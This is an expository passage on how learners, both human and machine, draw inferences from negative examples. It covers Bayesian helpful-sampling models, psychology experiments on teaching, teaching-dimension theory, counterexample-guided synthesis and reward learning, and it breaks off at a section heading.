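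That may well be too narrow. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that children being taught expect the lesson to be about a general kind of thing. Shafto and colleagues treat this expectation as a change to the prior, separate from the likelihood. An assistant with such a prior would start with more belief in "all furniture" or "everything", which could outweigh the pull towards chairs. Bayes' rule can combine the prior and the likelihood, but the formulas for choosing examples do not determine how strong the expectation should be.

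### What the inference depends on

Under strong sampling, the assistant learns very little from a bad example when almost everything is bad. If purchases ran up to 1,000 dollars and limits up to 999, the limits of 1, 2 and 3 would forbid 999, 998 and 997 purchases. A random bad purchase of 4 would leave each of these limits with a probability of 0.33. Voorspoels and colleagues see this as one reason good examples are usually more informative than bad ones. Helpful sampling at $\alpha = 1$ would still give the limit of 3 a probability of only 0.37, but at $\alpha = 4$ it would reach 0.79, almost as much as before. A careful teacher ignores most of the expensive purchases, so their number hardly matters.

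The inference also depends on what else the teacher could have shown. If the manager was choosing from old records and nobody had ever been told off for spending 2 or 3 dollars, then 4 was the cheapest bad purchase she had. She would have had the same choices under a limit of 1, 2 or 3, so the assistant's belief in each limit goes back to 0.33, however helpful she is. If she could have shown an accepted purchase instead, belief in a limit of 3 falls from 0.46 to 0.42 at $\alpha = 1$. An assistant that can't see the records has to guess which examples she could have chosen.

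The teacher has to know what the learner considers possible. Suppose the true limit is 1, and the manager thinks the assistant has already narrowed it down to 1 or 5. From her point of view, any bad purchase from 2 to 5 would rule out 5 equally well, and she happens to pick 4. If the assistant is still considering all nine limits and assumes $\alpha = 4$, it will give the true limit a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.21 if it assumes $\alpha = 1$ and 0.33 for a weak-sampling learner. The more skilled the assistant assumes the manager is, the worse it does when she has misjudged what it considers possible. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* includes a proof that small differences between what teacher and learner assume have only small effects, but the manager's mistake here is large.

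Finally, the possible rules have to be *nested*, which means that for any two of them, one allows everything the other allows and more. Spending limits are nested, since a limit of 3 dollars allows whatever a limit of 2 does. The rules are not nested if the assistant is choosing between a limit of 3 and a minimum of 5, which the company might set because the shop charges a fee on small purchases and it wants people to ask before paying it. The limit allows purchases of 1, 2 and 3 dollars, while the minimum allows 5 to 10. The manager's bad example is a purchase of 4 dollars, which both rules forbid. The limit forbids seven purchases and the minimum only four, so strong sampling favours the minimum. One round of helpful sampling at $\alpha = 1$ does too, giving the minimum a probability of 0.65 and the limit 0.35. The assistant has moved towards the rule that allows more purchases, but because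 that rule forbids the cheaper ones, the probability that 3 dollars is allowed has dropped from 0.50 to 0.35, even though the manager chose the example to help.

With crossing rules, a bad example can also make another case more acceptable. If a purchase of 9 is marked as bad, the assistant can rule out the minimum and then be sure that 3 is allowed. This follows from elimination alone, so it works even if a script rather than a person picked the record.

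The rejected December chair raises the same difficulty. "No furniture" and "no December orders" both forbid it, but the first rule allows a December pen and the second allows a June chair. If the assistant considers only these two rules, the December chair leaves the probability of each at a half, and the assistant learns nothing new about whether a June chair would be acceptable. A June chair would have been a clearer example for the first rule, and a December pen for the second. But the assistant might also consider a narrower rule that forbids only furniture ordered in December. The December chair is the only bad order under that rule, so the manager would have had to show it. If the three rules start out equally likely and the assistant assumes one round of helpful sampling at $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the narrow rule rises to 2/3, and the probability that a June chair is acceptable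 rises from 2/3 to 5/6.

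## What people choose as bad examples and what others infer

The petty cash calculations assume that the manager picks a bad purchase close to the limit and that the assistant expects her to. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, mostly in small games where one person chooses examples and another guesses the rule. Teachers tend to choose bad examples close to the rule's boundary. Learners often take that into account, though less reliably than the formulas assume.

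### Where teachers put their bad examples

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with a game about a rectangle on a square board. The teacher can see the rectangle and clicks on the board to help a learner work out where it is. A green circle appears if the click is inside the rectangle, and a red cross if it is outside. Seventy-three students at the University of Louisville took part. Eighteen taught first and then learned, while the rest only learned. Nobody had a live partner, so the teachers had to imagine the learner.

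The researchers divided the space outside the rectangle into three rings and compared the density of bad examples in each. Adjusted for area, the ring nearest the rectangle had 97% of the bad examples, the middle ring had 3% and the outer ring had none. If the teachers had clicked at random, each ring would have had about a third. These figures come from 16 teachers, because the other two gave only good examples. Teachers also put their good examples near the edges, with 87% in the corners of the rectangle after adjusting for area.

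People also stay near the boundary when they teach more complicated rules. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, collected examples from 39 online workers teaching a friend four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits" or "ends in s". The workers could write as many strings as they liked, and marked each one as matching the rule or not. One worker taught "ends in s" with "sneezes" (yes), "breeze" (no) and "lots" (yes).

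About half the strings were bad examples, and many were near misses. The workers often made one by changing a character or two in a good example, so 1234 might come soon after 12345. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings within two edits of each other, they found 3.27 groups per set of examples, compared with about 5 expected by chance. A good example came first in 102 of the 130 groups they counted.

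In the rectangle game, by contrast, the bad points were close to the boundary but not to the good points. This may be because the learner has different things to find out in the two games. Someone looking for a rectangle already knows that only position matters, and a bad point just outside an edge helps to locate that edge. A string has a length, an order and several kinds of character, and the learner doesn't know which of these the rule is about. Showing 1234 next to 12345 suggests that the rule is about length, because little else differs between them. Winston's teacher did much the same when he pushed the uprights of the arch together. Most of the workers had no experience of programming or of rules like these, so they probably came up with the method themselves.

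Ouyang and Frank then showed each set of examples to ten other people. Many worked out the rule from a handful of strings, but some arrived at one that was too narrow or too broad. For example, some thought the five digits had to go up in order, which 12345 and 1234 don't rule out. The workers also mislabeled 6.6% of their strings. Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors could be especially damaging if the learner expects a helpful teacher. That seems likely, since a trusting learner draws stronger conclusions from every example, including mislabeled ones.

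Two simple programs also learned from these examples. Each chose between three similar rules, such as "five digits", "five characters" and "any number of digits". The first program treated the strings as a random selection, and the second treated them as picked by a teacher to help the first. The second program generally did better, and in one comparison its accuracy was 0.8 while the first program's was 0.25. It had no advantage at $\alpha = 1$, where the teacher only mildly prefers better examples, so people may well choose more carefully than that. The test was small, and the second program considered only sets of examples that people had actually written.

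Teachers who can't use bad examples have to show a category's limits using only good ones. Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students at Berkeley a set of 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, and asked them to pick three that would teach someone how long the lines usually were. Nearly half picked a short one, a medium one and a long one, a mix that three cards drawn at random would give only about 18% of the time. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared several ways of choosing examples of a category with the choices people made. Picking examples that together represent the category well matched people's choices best, with or without some extra weight on diversity. Picking only for diversity, or only the most typical cases, matched them less well.

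Real teachers also seem to know things about learners that the standard model leaves out. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach three short bead patterns by making one ten-bead necklace in two colours. The patterns could overlap or have spare beads between them, so the learner could easily misread the necklace. In one case, a necklace of seven beads in one colour then three in the other fits 13 wrong sets of patterns, while one that switches back and forth fits 46. The teachers tended to make simple necklaces, as the model of a helpful teacher predicts.

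But when another 295 people tried to recover the patterns, they did best with the necklaces people had made and less well with those the model had chosen. The model matched the teachers better after Ham and colleagues added a preference for patterns that run in order from left to right, the way a learner would probably read them. A learner that relies on the standard formula will miss hints like this.

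### How learners read a bad example

The learners in the rectangle game saw two marked points and drew the rectangle they thought was there. When the researchers told them a teacher had chosen the points, they tended to draw an edge close to any bad point. Learners without a teacher picked two points themselves, found out whether each was inside, and then drew their rectangles. They showed no reliable tendency to put an edge near the bad points. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the two groups had different points as well as different beliefs about where the points came from.

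One result departed from the model. Given one good point and one bad, a learner who trusts the teacher should place the good point near a corner of the rectangle. Students who had already taught did this, although the effect was weak. Those who had only learned kept the good point away from the corners, as the learners without a teacher did. Shafto and colleagues suggest that having a turn as the teacher may have affected how people learned. If so, some learners may need to have chosen examples themselves before they can see what a choice implies, even when they know a teacher made it.

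In the rectangle game, a bad point shows where the rectangle stops. A bad example can also make people believe that a property extends further than they had thought. Voorspoels and colleagues, who simulated this effect with Mozart and the falling rock, also tested it on 175 students at the University of Leuven, using 12 topics that included music, fruit, ships and insects. The students read that one thing had an unfamiliar property, such as Mozart's music producing alpha waves in the brain. They then judged how likely something fairly similar, such as Nirvana's music, was to have it too.

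On average across the topics, they put the chance at 35%. The average rose to 54% when they also read that something much less similar, such as the sound of a falling rock, did not have the property. This was a moderate effect, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual ratings) of 0.55.

The students also wrote down a rule that would explain what they had read. After the distant bad example, those whose rule covered the whole category, such as "all music", put the chance for the similar case at 73%, while those with a narrower rule put it at about 25%. Ruling out "all sounds" should by itself have made Nirvana less likely, but the students also moved towards the widest remaining rule. Voorspoels and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the belief in narrower rules shifted to that rule, although the true figure could plausibly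 be between 2% and 51%.

A second experiment found the same pattern with animals. In it, 79 students read that dogs had a property, and in some cases also that magpies did not. They then judged whether donkeys had it. Reading about magpies made them more confident that donkeys did. The students' rules for a whole class of animal outnumbered their narrower ones by about two to one without the bad example and about six to one with it. The effect on their ratings was smaller than in the first experiment (*d* = 0.36), probably because they already put the chance at 56% without the bad example.

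How close the bad example should be depends on what the learner wants to know. In *Raising argument strength using negative evidence*, Heussen, Voorspoels and colleagues asked students to choose the better of two arguments that Bach's music produces alpha waves. One argument's only premise was that Shostakovich's music does. The other had the further premise that AC/DC's does not. In the first experiment, students chose the argument with the bad example nearly half the time when the example came from a contrasting group, as AC/DC does, but only about a fifth of the time when it came from the same group, as Haydn would.

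In a second experiment, Heussen and colleagues included the falling rock, and people found the argument for Bach much less attractive with the rock than with AC/DC. The rock suggests that music in general has the effect, which helps the argument for Nirvana but adds little for Bach, whose music is already so similar to Shostakovich's. AC/DC suggests that the effect is specific to classical music, which is what someone wondering about Bach needs to know.

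The evidence for these closer bad examples is mixed. Voorspoels and colleagues found that telling people about Metallica did not make them more confident about Bach. They think average confidence may have had no room to rise, since it was already 72% and never went much above 75% in any of their experiments. When Heussen and colleagues had 14 students rate each argument before and after hearing the bad example, ratings rose in 34% of responses for contrasting examples and 6% for examples from the same group. Even with contrasting examples, ratings most often stayed the same.

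### The same example with a different story

The strongest evidence that the reason for showing an example matters comes from experiments that keep the example the same and change what people believe about how it was chosen. Shafto and colleagues did this with their cards, showing 84 people three lines and asking how likely nine other lines were to belong to the same group. Some people saw cards that the earlier students had chosen for teaching, and others saw cards drawn at random. In both cases, the researchers told some people that a teacher had picked the cards and told the rest that the cards were random.

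People generalised most narrowly from random cards that they believed a teacher had chosen. Random cards tend to have lines of similar length, and someone who thinks a teacher chose them will take the shortest and longest lines as the limits. People generalised most broadly from a teacher's widely spaced cards that they believed were random. The story about where the cards came from therefore affected their ratings. The cards were all good examples, but people who wrongly believed a teacher had chosen them made the same kind of mistake as an assistant that infers a $500 limit from a record that a script happened to select.

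The closest test for bad examples is the third experiment by Voorspoels and colleagues, in which 200 online workers in the United States answered questions like the one about Mozart and Nirvana. One group learned that people in an earlier experiment had judged the bad example helpful. The other group picked one of 49 cards lying face down on the screen. They believed that each card had a different fact on it, but they saw the same bad example whichever card they picked.

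In the first group, the bad example made people more willing to extend the property (*d* = 0.41). In the group that picked a card, *d* was 0.07, and the data were about seven times more probable if the bad example had no effect than if it had one. The theory predicts these results if people assume helpful sampling in the first case and weak sampling in the second. Nobody had told the students in the first two experiments how the facts were chosen, so they presumably assumed that the experimenter had picked the facts for a reason, as people do in most conversations.

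The two groups also had different practice and filler questions. The first group got additional facts that were useful, while the second got a mixture that included some rather irrelevant ones. Voorspoels and colleagues did this to make each story believable, since a supposedly random deck that produced only useful facts would have looked suspicious. But people may therefore have learned how useful the facts tended to be from these questions as well as from the description. The experiment can't show whether the description alone would have been enough.

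Young children also seem to care why someone chose an example. Lawson, Sipone and Harris (2023), in *Accentuate the negative*, tested 98 children aged three to five. Some heard that the experimenter had grabbed pictures from a box without looking, and others that the experimenter had picked them to help teach the children about animals. The experimenter showed them a picture of a hawk and said that hawks have "omat bones", and a picture of a donkey and said that donkeys do not. The children then had to say whether seagulls have omat bones.

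When the children thought the pictures were there to teach them, they extended the property 70% of the time, compared with 52% when they thought the experimenter had grabbed the pictures without looking. When the donkey had omat bones too, the figures were 57% and 52%, not a significant difference. The children could answer only yes or no, so 52% is about what they would get by guessing. The study also had no version with just the hawk. It therefore shows that the reason for choosing a bad example affects how children use it, but not that the bad example made them more confident than they would have been without it.

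The younger children needed the experimenter to say outright that the donkey lacked the property. In some trials the experimenter said instead that donkeys have "ulnar bones", so the children had to infer that donkeys don't have omat bones. Only the five-year-olds reliably extended the property in that case. Lawson and colleagues aren't sure whether the younger children missed the contrast, or noticed it but didn't expect a helpful adult to be so unclear.

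Bosch (2020), in *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, gave people several examples of a target category, only some of which had a new property, and varied how diverse the contrasting examples were. More diverse contrasts made people less willing to extend the property, and this effect was the same whether people thought the examples had been chosen by weak or strong sampling.

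But those are both kinds of random sampling, and Bosch did not test examples from a helpful teacher. The theory predicts only a small difference between these two kinds in many situations, including the petty cash case. In the simulations by Voorspoels and colleagues, strong sampling raised the estimate for Nirvana much less than helpful sampling did. So Bosch's result is compatible with theirs.

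Bosch's participants also had to explain why only some of the good examples had the property. In *People generate naïve theories to explain probabilistic outcomes*, a follow-up with the same basic task, players lost ten points for four out of six bananas. Most participants came up with a rule to explain this, such as that those four were fresher. Participants in the earlier study also seem to have thought that the property marked out a subgroup of the target, although no such subgroup existed. When every target example had the property, the diversity of the contrasts no longer had any effect.

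With a single target example, the effect of diversity reverses. Kalkstein, Bosch and Kleiman (2020), in *The Contrast Diversity Effect*, found that more diverse bad examples made people extend the property further. This happened only if the bad examples all belonged to one category that excluded the target, and if that category and the target obviously belonged to the same larger category. A varied set of bad examples can therefore suggest a broader or a narrower lesson, depending on the good examples shown with it. For the purchasing assistant, ten different rejected orders may be hard to interpret if the company has also been inconsistent about which orders it accepts.

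### What the teacher leaves out

A learner can also draw conclusions from what a teacher doesn't show. A teacher who knows everything a toy can do, and wants to explain it, would normally demonstrate all of its functions, so if she demonstrates only one, the learner has reason to think there are no others. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this on 85 children aged four and five with a toy made of coloured plastic pipes. Pulling one tube made the toy squeak. The toy also had a hidden light, a musical pad and a mirror inside a tube.

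For some of the children, the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak. Others saw the same demonstration, but the experimenter then broke off to take care of something else. A third group saw the experimenter discover the squeak, apparently by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked:

| What the children saw | Kinds of action they tried | Other functions they found, out of 3 |
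|---|---|---|
| A complete lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An accidental discovery | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children who had seen a complete lesson found fewer of the other functions. This did not happen when the experimenter gave the same lesson but was interrupted. A teacher who has to leave in the middle might have had more to show, so the lack of further demonstrations no longer suggests that there is nothing else to find.

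Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated the complete lesson, the interrupted lesson and the free play with preschoolers in Hungary, using a new toy. The study also included two other groups, for a total of 148 children. As in the original study, children who saw a complete lesson tried fewer kinds of action than those who saw an interrupted one, averaging 4.44 compared with 6.16. They also found an average of 0.72 other functions, the same as in the original study. This was significantly fewer than children in free play found, but the comparison with the other experimental groups narrowly missed the stricter threshold that Zsoldos and Király had set. Unlike in the original study, the children played for about the same length of time whatever they had seen.

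In the two new groups, the children explored the toy until they found a function themselves. The experimenter then briefly took it away and told one group "This is how this toy can be played with!" and the other only "Super". After getting the toy back, the first group tried 5.75 kinds of action and the second 6.09, and neither differed significantly from free play. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can work together. The result also fits a sampling explanation, because the child had picked the function, so the fact that the adult hadn't shown any others was little evidence that there were none.

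There are two reasons for caution about this. Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children in these two groups who wouldn't explore or couldn't find a function, so the remaining children may have been keener explorers. When they combined the groups, children who had heard the teaching remark tried about one fewer kind of action than those who hadn't, whether or not they had seen a demonstration.

The same reasoning should apply to a set of bad examples. If the manager takes the assistant through the kinds of order the company rejects and never mentions express delivery, the assistant has some reason to think it is allowed. The adults in the study by Stegall and colleagues reasoned this way about the barn that the rules didn't mention. If a phone call interrupts the manager halfway through, the assistant should be less sure, because the list may be incomplete.

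The lesson may also have been meant for someone else. In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues showed 64 children the squeak in one of four ways. Children who were taught directly then found an average of 0.50 other functions, compared with 0.75 for those who watched another child being taught, 1.31 for those who watched the experimenter teach their own parent, and 1.00 for those who saw the experimenter make the toy squeak just for fun. The children apparently treated a lesson for another child as meant for them, but not a lesson for an adult, who might already know other things about toys.

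Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule out that the children paid less attention to their parents than to an unfamiliar child, although the children were equally likely to learn about the squeak in both cases. If the children were reasoning about what the other person knew, the purchasing assistant needs to do the same. If the manager chose the chair as an example for colleagues who know the company better, she may have left out information that the assistant needs.

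## How much a well-chosen set of examples can convey

*Machine teaching* is the study of how to choose examples by calculation. The teacher knows the target, such as the company's spending limit, and looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a particular learner to it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses an imagined geologist to explain why a teacher who knows the answer still needs examples. She knows where the boundaries between types of rock lie but can't put them straight into a student's mind, so she has to pick rocks to show. The same mathematics describes an attacker who corrupts a spam filter with a few specially written emails.

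### Finding a limit with two orders

Suppose the purchasing assistant knows that the company's spending limit is between 0 and 1,000 dollars, and it needs to estimate the limit to within 10 dollars. That means an error of at most $\varepsilon = 0.01$ as a share of the range.

The limit must lie between the highest price the company accepted and the lowest it rejected. If the assistant sees $n$ random orders spread over the range, neighbouring prices are about $1000/n$ dollars apart, so it needs roughly 100 orders to narrow the limit to a range of about 10 dollars. If it can ask about any price, it can start at 500 dollars and halve the remaining range with each answer, bringing the range below 8 dollars after seven questions. A manager who knows that the limit is 500 dollars needs to show only two orders, an accepted one for 495 dollars and a rejected one for 505.

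| How the assistant gets its examples | Number needed | Within 10 dollars | Within 1 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | grows like $1/\varepsilon$ | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| By asking questions | grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 7 | 10 |
| From a teacher | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses the gap between learning from random examples and learning by asking questions as its standard illustration of what asking can save. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) points out that a learner that asks questions has to explore to find the boundary, while a teacher can go straight to it.

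The assistant doesn't have to know that the manager chose these two orders. Any limit that fits both is within 10 dollars of the right one, so even a learner that assumes they are random records will get close enough.

### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how hard a family of rules is to teach. For each rule, they look for the smallest set of correctly labelled examples that fits that rule and no other. The *teaching dimension* is the size of this set for the rule that needs the most examples:

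$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

Here $C$ is the family, $c$ is one of its rules, and $\mathcal{T}(c)$ contains every set of examples that only $c$ fits. The petty cash limits of 1 to 9 dollars have a teaching dimension of 2. A rejected purchase of 2 dollars is enough to teach a limit of 1, and an accepted purchase of 9 dollars is enough to teach a limit of 9. Each limit from 2 to 8 needs one accepted purchase and one rejected purchase.

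Rules with several conditions need more bad examples. Suppose the company's order form has five tick boxes, and the company may require, forbid or ignore a tick in each. That gives $3^5 = 243$ possible rules. The true rule requires a budget code and a signature and forbids express delivery. Goldman and Kearns prove that a rule with $r$ conditions takes $r+2$ examples to teach, or one fewer if every box matters, so this one takes five. Two are accepted orders that agree on the three important boxes and differ on the other two, which shows that those two don't matter. The other three are near misses, each breaking one of the three conditions.

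Winston's teacher used the same kind of pair, and the proof shows that a teacher can't leave out any of these pairs if the learner may pick any rule that fits. With only two bad orders, the learner could choose one condition that each order breaks and make a rule from those two. This rule would fit every example but omit a condition the company cares about.

Goldman and Kearns teach a rectangle on a grid by putting good examples in two opposite corners and bad ones just outside each of the four sides. The students who acted as teachers in Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game chose much the same places.

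### When bad examples are essential

Suppose a company bans at most one of the 1,000 items in a catalogue. If it bans staplers, a learner can identify the rule from a single example of a rejected stapler. Good examples alone are never enough, because they also fit the rule "everything is allowed".

*Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) describes an infinite version of this problem. However many accepted items the learner has seen, a missing item may be banned or may not have come up yet, so no method can reliably find the right rule from good examples alone. With bad examples, the learner can guess that everything is allowed and revise that guess if it sees a rejection.

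Now suppose the company approves at most one of 1,000 suppliers. One accepted order identifies the approved supplier, while each rejected order rules out only one. Even after 999 suppliers have been ruled out, the assistant can't tell whether the last one is approved. Bad examples are therefore most valuable when the company forbids very little, and nearly useless in a case like this, where it allows at most one supplier.

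Each family also contains one rule that is very hard to teach. To show that no supplier is approved, the manager needs all 1,000 rejections, so the teaching dimension is 1,000. If the assistant already knew that the company had approved exactly one supplier, the teaching dimension would be 1.

### A learner that knows someone chose the examples

Most people would not need 1,000 rejections. If the manager had an approved supplier to show, she would have shown it, so a single rejection suggests that there isn't one. *Recursive teaching* turns this reasoning into a procedure:

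1. Find the rules that the teacher can identify with the fewest examples, and set them aside.
2. Teach the remaining rules as if they were the only possibilities.
3. Repeat until no rules are left.

If each rule approves either one supplier or none, a teacher needs only one accepted order to teach any rule that approves a supplier. Once the teacher has set those rules aside, only "no approved supplier" remains. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) gives this family of rules a recursive teaching dimension of 1, however many suppliers there are.

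Teaching a petty cash limit also takes one example instead of two. Once the teacher has set aside a limit of 1 dollar, a 3-dollar purchase shown as a bad example can only mean a limit of 2 dollars, and the same reasoning applies to each higher limit. The Bayesian assistant drew the same conclusion about a manager who always picks the best bad example.

In *preference-based teaching*, the teacher and learner agree on an order of preference among the rules, and the learner picks the most preferred rule that fits the examples. For finite families of rules, this takes as many examples in the worst case as recursive teaching. If the manager and the assistant both prefer the strictest rule, the two accepted order forms are enough without the three near misses, because the assistant keeps every condition that both forms meet.

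The saving depends on the assistant being right about how the manager chose the example. If the company has approved one supplier out of 1,000 and a script picks the example at random, it will pick a rejected supplier 999 times in 1,000. An assistant that expects recursive teaching will then wrongly conclude that the company has approved no suppliers.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a learner whose teacher isn't choosing examples well can either go back to asking questions or explain what kind of examples it needs. For instance, a learner that doesn't know the threshold can still tell the teacher that 0.29 and 0.31 would be good examples if it were 0.3.

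### Keeping examples from becoming a code

A teacher and learner who can agree on anything in advance could cheat in a way theorists call *collusion*. They could number the suppliers and the rules, and let any order from supplier 7 stand for rule 7. One example would then be enough to convey each rule, but only as a code.

Goldman and Kearns prevent it by requiring the examples to work for every learner that picks a rule consistent with them. This requirement is also why they need 1,000 rejections to teach that no supplier is approved. In *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (1993), Goldman and Mathias instead let the teacher tailor the examples to one learner. Their safeguard, which most later work has adopted according to Fallat and colleagues, is that further correct examples must not change the learner's mind once it has the right rule. The numbering code can fail this test. If the assistant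 sees orders from suppliers 7 and 12, and both rule 7 and rule 12 fit them, it can't tell which rule the manager means.

Fallat and colleagues think this safeguard still allows some codes. Suppose the company accepts orders in two neighbouring quarters of the year, which could be any of four pairs. The manager could show one accepted order from either the earlier or the later quarter of the pair. Both conventions pass the test, but an assistant that doesn't know which one she uses can't tell whether an order from the second quarter means "first and second" or "second and third".

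They propose a stricter condition, under which the teacher can't use a convention if the same examples, matched to the rules differently, would also work. They prove that preference-based teaching needs as few examples as any method that meets this condition for a family of rules and all the finite families within it. Preference-based teaching needs two examples for the four pairs of quarters.

### Examples made for one learner

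Many modern learners use optimisation to pick one rule instead of keeping track of every rule that fits, which can change what the teacher should show. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) extends teaching dimension to three common methods of this kind, including ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero.

Zhu and colleagues work through a small example that we can think of as estimating the price of a pen. The learner sees that $x$ pens cost $y$ dollars and estimates the price as $xy/(x^2+\lambda)$, where a larger $\lambda$ pulls the estimate closer to zero. If $\lambda$ is 1, an accurate record of one pen for 1 dollar gives an estimate of only 50 cents. The teacher can correct for this by showing one pen for 2 dollars, which gives an estimate of exactly 1 dollar.

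A learner with a $\lambda$ of 2 would infer 67 cents from the same record, and one that believed the record would infer 2 dollars. But if the learner with a $\lambda$ of 2 knows which kind of learner the teacher chose the record for, it can work out that she meant 1 dollar. So the best example for one learner can be false, and another learner may need to know who it was for to interpret it correctly.

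### Counterexamples from a checker

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* is a method by which software writes programs. One part of the system proposes a program, and a checker looks for a case on which it fails. The system then proposes another program that takes this counterexample into account, and repeats the process until the checker finds no more failures.

Jha and Seshia illustrate this with a program that must recognise the points inside a small square centred on the origin. The first candidate accepts every point. A checker that always returns the failure closest to the origin might give (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which locate all four sides. A checker that returns any failure it finds might start with a point hundreds of steps away.

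*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) proves that a learner can eventually find programs from exactly the same families whether or not the checker provides closer counterexamples. This is true whether the learner's memory is unlimited or it can keep only a fixed amount of information. A learner that gets a distant counterexample can search for a closer one itself by proposing programs that each accept just one point and seeing which ones the checker rejects.

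That search takes extra rounds, and Jha and Seshia did not study how the type of counterexample affects speed, so near misses may still save a lot of time. For finite families, Jha and Seshia show that the number of examples needed for the hardest program is at least the teaching dimension.

A checker might only be able to return failures smaller than some good example the learner has already seen. Software testers do something similar when they make small changes to a correct run to look for bugs. A learner could not find a spending limit with such a checker, because every bad purchase is larger than every good one.

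If the learner has unlimited memory, this restriction never helps it learn more. If its memory is limited, the restriction makes some families impossible to learn but others possible. The checker's answers depend on the earlier good examples, so the learner can use those answers to reconstruct examples it has forgotten.

### Teaching a reward function

Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest set of examples is equivalent to a problem called *set cover*. Each example rules out some wrong answers, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest set, but repeatedly choosing the example that rules out the most remaining wrong answers comes reasonably close.

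Brown and Niekum (2019) applied the same idea to reward functions. Their teacher prepares in advance a small set of demonstrations that together rule out the wrong reward functions. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the teacher watch the learner's progress, like a driving instructor who notices that a student can't reverse into a parking space and demonstrates that next. Their main method requires the teacher to know exactly how the learner updates its beliefs.

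*Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. The teacher only has to know how the learner currently behaves. She then shows it something that she would be likely to do but the learner would be unlikely to do.

In both of these interactive methods, the teacher demonstrates only good behaviour, so they don't show how much a deliberate failure would add. More recent work on teaching reward functions, such as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), also uses comparisons and corrections, which give the learner a worse option next to a better one.

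### When the learner can't see what matters

Even perfect demonstrations can mislead a learner that doesn't notice what the teacher cares about. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) illustrates this with a corridor of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner has to keep moving and can recognise only the middle cell.

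The best behaviour is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, which earns an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. But the learner sees only how often the teacher visits the middle cell, so it can't distinguish this from going left and alternating between the first two cells, which earns −0.75.

The teacher can limit the learner's losses by demonstrating worse behaviour. If she alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, she earns 0.25. The learner may still confuse right with left, but it will lose only 0.25 per step. A learner that assumes this demonstration is the best possible behaviour would be wrong, even though the teacher chose it to help.

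Haug and colleagues define the *teaching risk* to measure how much of the reward depends on things the learner can't see:

$$\rho(A; w) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} \langle w, v \rangle$$

The vector $w$ contains the true reward weights, scaled to length 1, and the matrix $A$ describes what the learner can see. Any $v$ with $Av = 0$ is a difference that the learner can't detect. The teaching risk runs from 0, when the learner can see everything that affects the reward, to 1, when it can see nothing that does. If the learner can't see any difference between its behaviour and the teacher's, their total rewards differ by at most the teaching risk times the true difference in their behaviour.

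In the corridor, the risk is 1 because the only cell the learner recognises has no reward. The teacher can reduce the risk by teaching the learner to recognise more cells. Adding the last cell lowers the risk to 0.77, and adding the first cell as well lowers it to 0.45. For the purchasing assistant, this would be like adding dates to records that had none.

The teaching risk can be too pessimistic, though. Once the learner recognises the last cell, the risk is still 0.77, but the learner can copy the best behaviour exactly because no other behaviour visits that cell as often. In Haug and colleagues' simulations on larger grids, learners also often did well despite a fairly high risk. Still, the learners' results became more consistent as the risk fell, and a teacher who chose new features to reduce the risk did significantly better than one who chose them at random.

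## Learning a reward from failures

A learner that can see everything relevant still has to work out how much each thing matters. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer this from behaviour, by looking for a reward function that would explain what someone did. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and looks for a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, that scores well.

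Suppose a robot is learning to carry coffee across an office by watching people do it. It describes each trip with three numbers, called features: whether any coffee spilled (0 or 1), how fast the person walked and how much noise they made. A quiet trip at a moderate pace with no spill might be (0, 2, 1). The robot assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these:

$$R = w_{\text{spill}} \cdot \text{spill} + w_{\text{speed}} \cdot \text{speed} + w_{\text{noise}} \cdot \text{noise}$$

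A positive weight means people want more of something, and a negative weight means they want less. The robot has to find the three weights.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If everyone carries the coffee down the left side of a corridor, they may be taking the shortest route or keeping off the carpet on the right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a reward function that gives every action the same score fits this behavior, because it makes every route equally good.

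Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all the weights, for example, never changes which trip is best. But the shortest-route and carpet explanations lead to different behaviour if someone blocks the left side. More trips down the left won't help the robot choose between the two explanations, but a trip marked as a failure might, because it shows something the people were avoiding.

### Matching successes and moving away from failures

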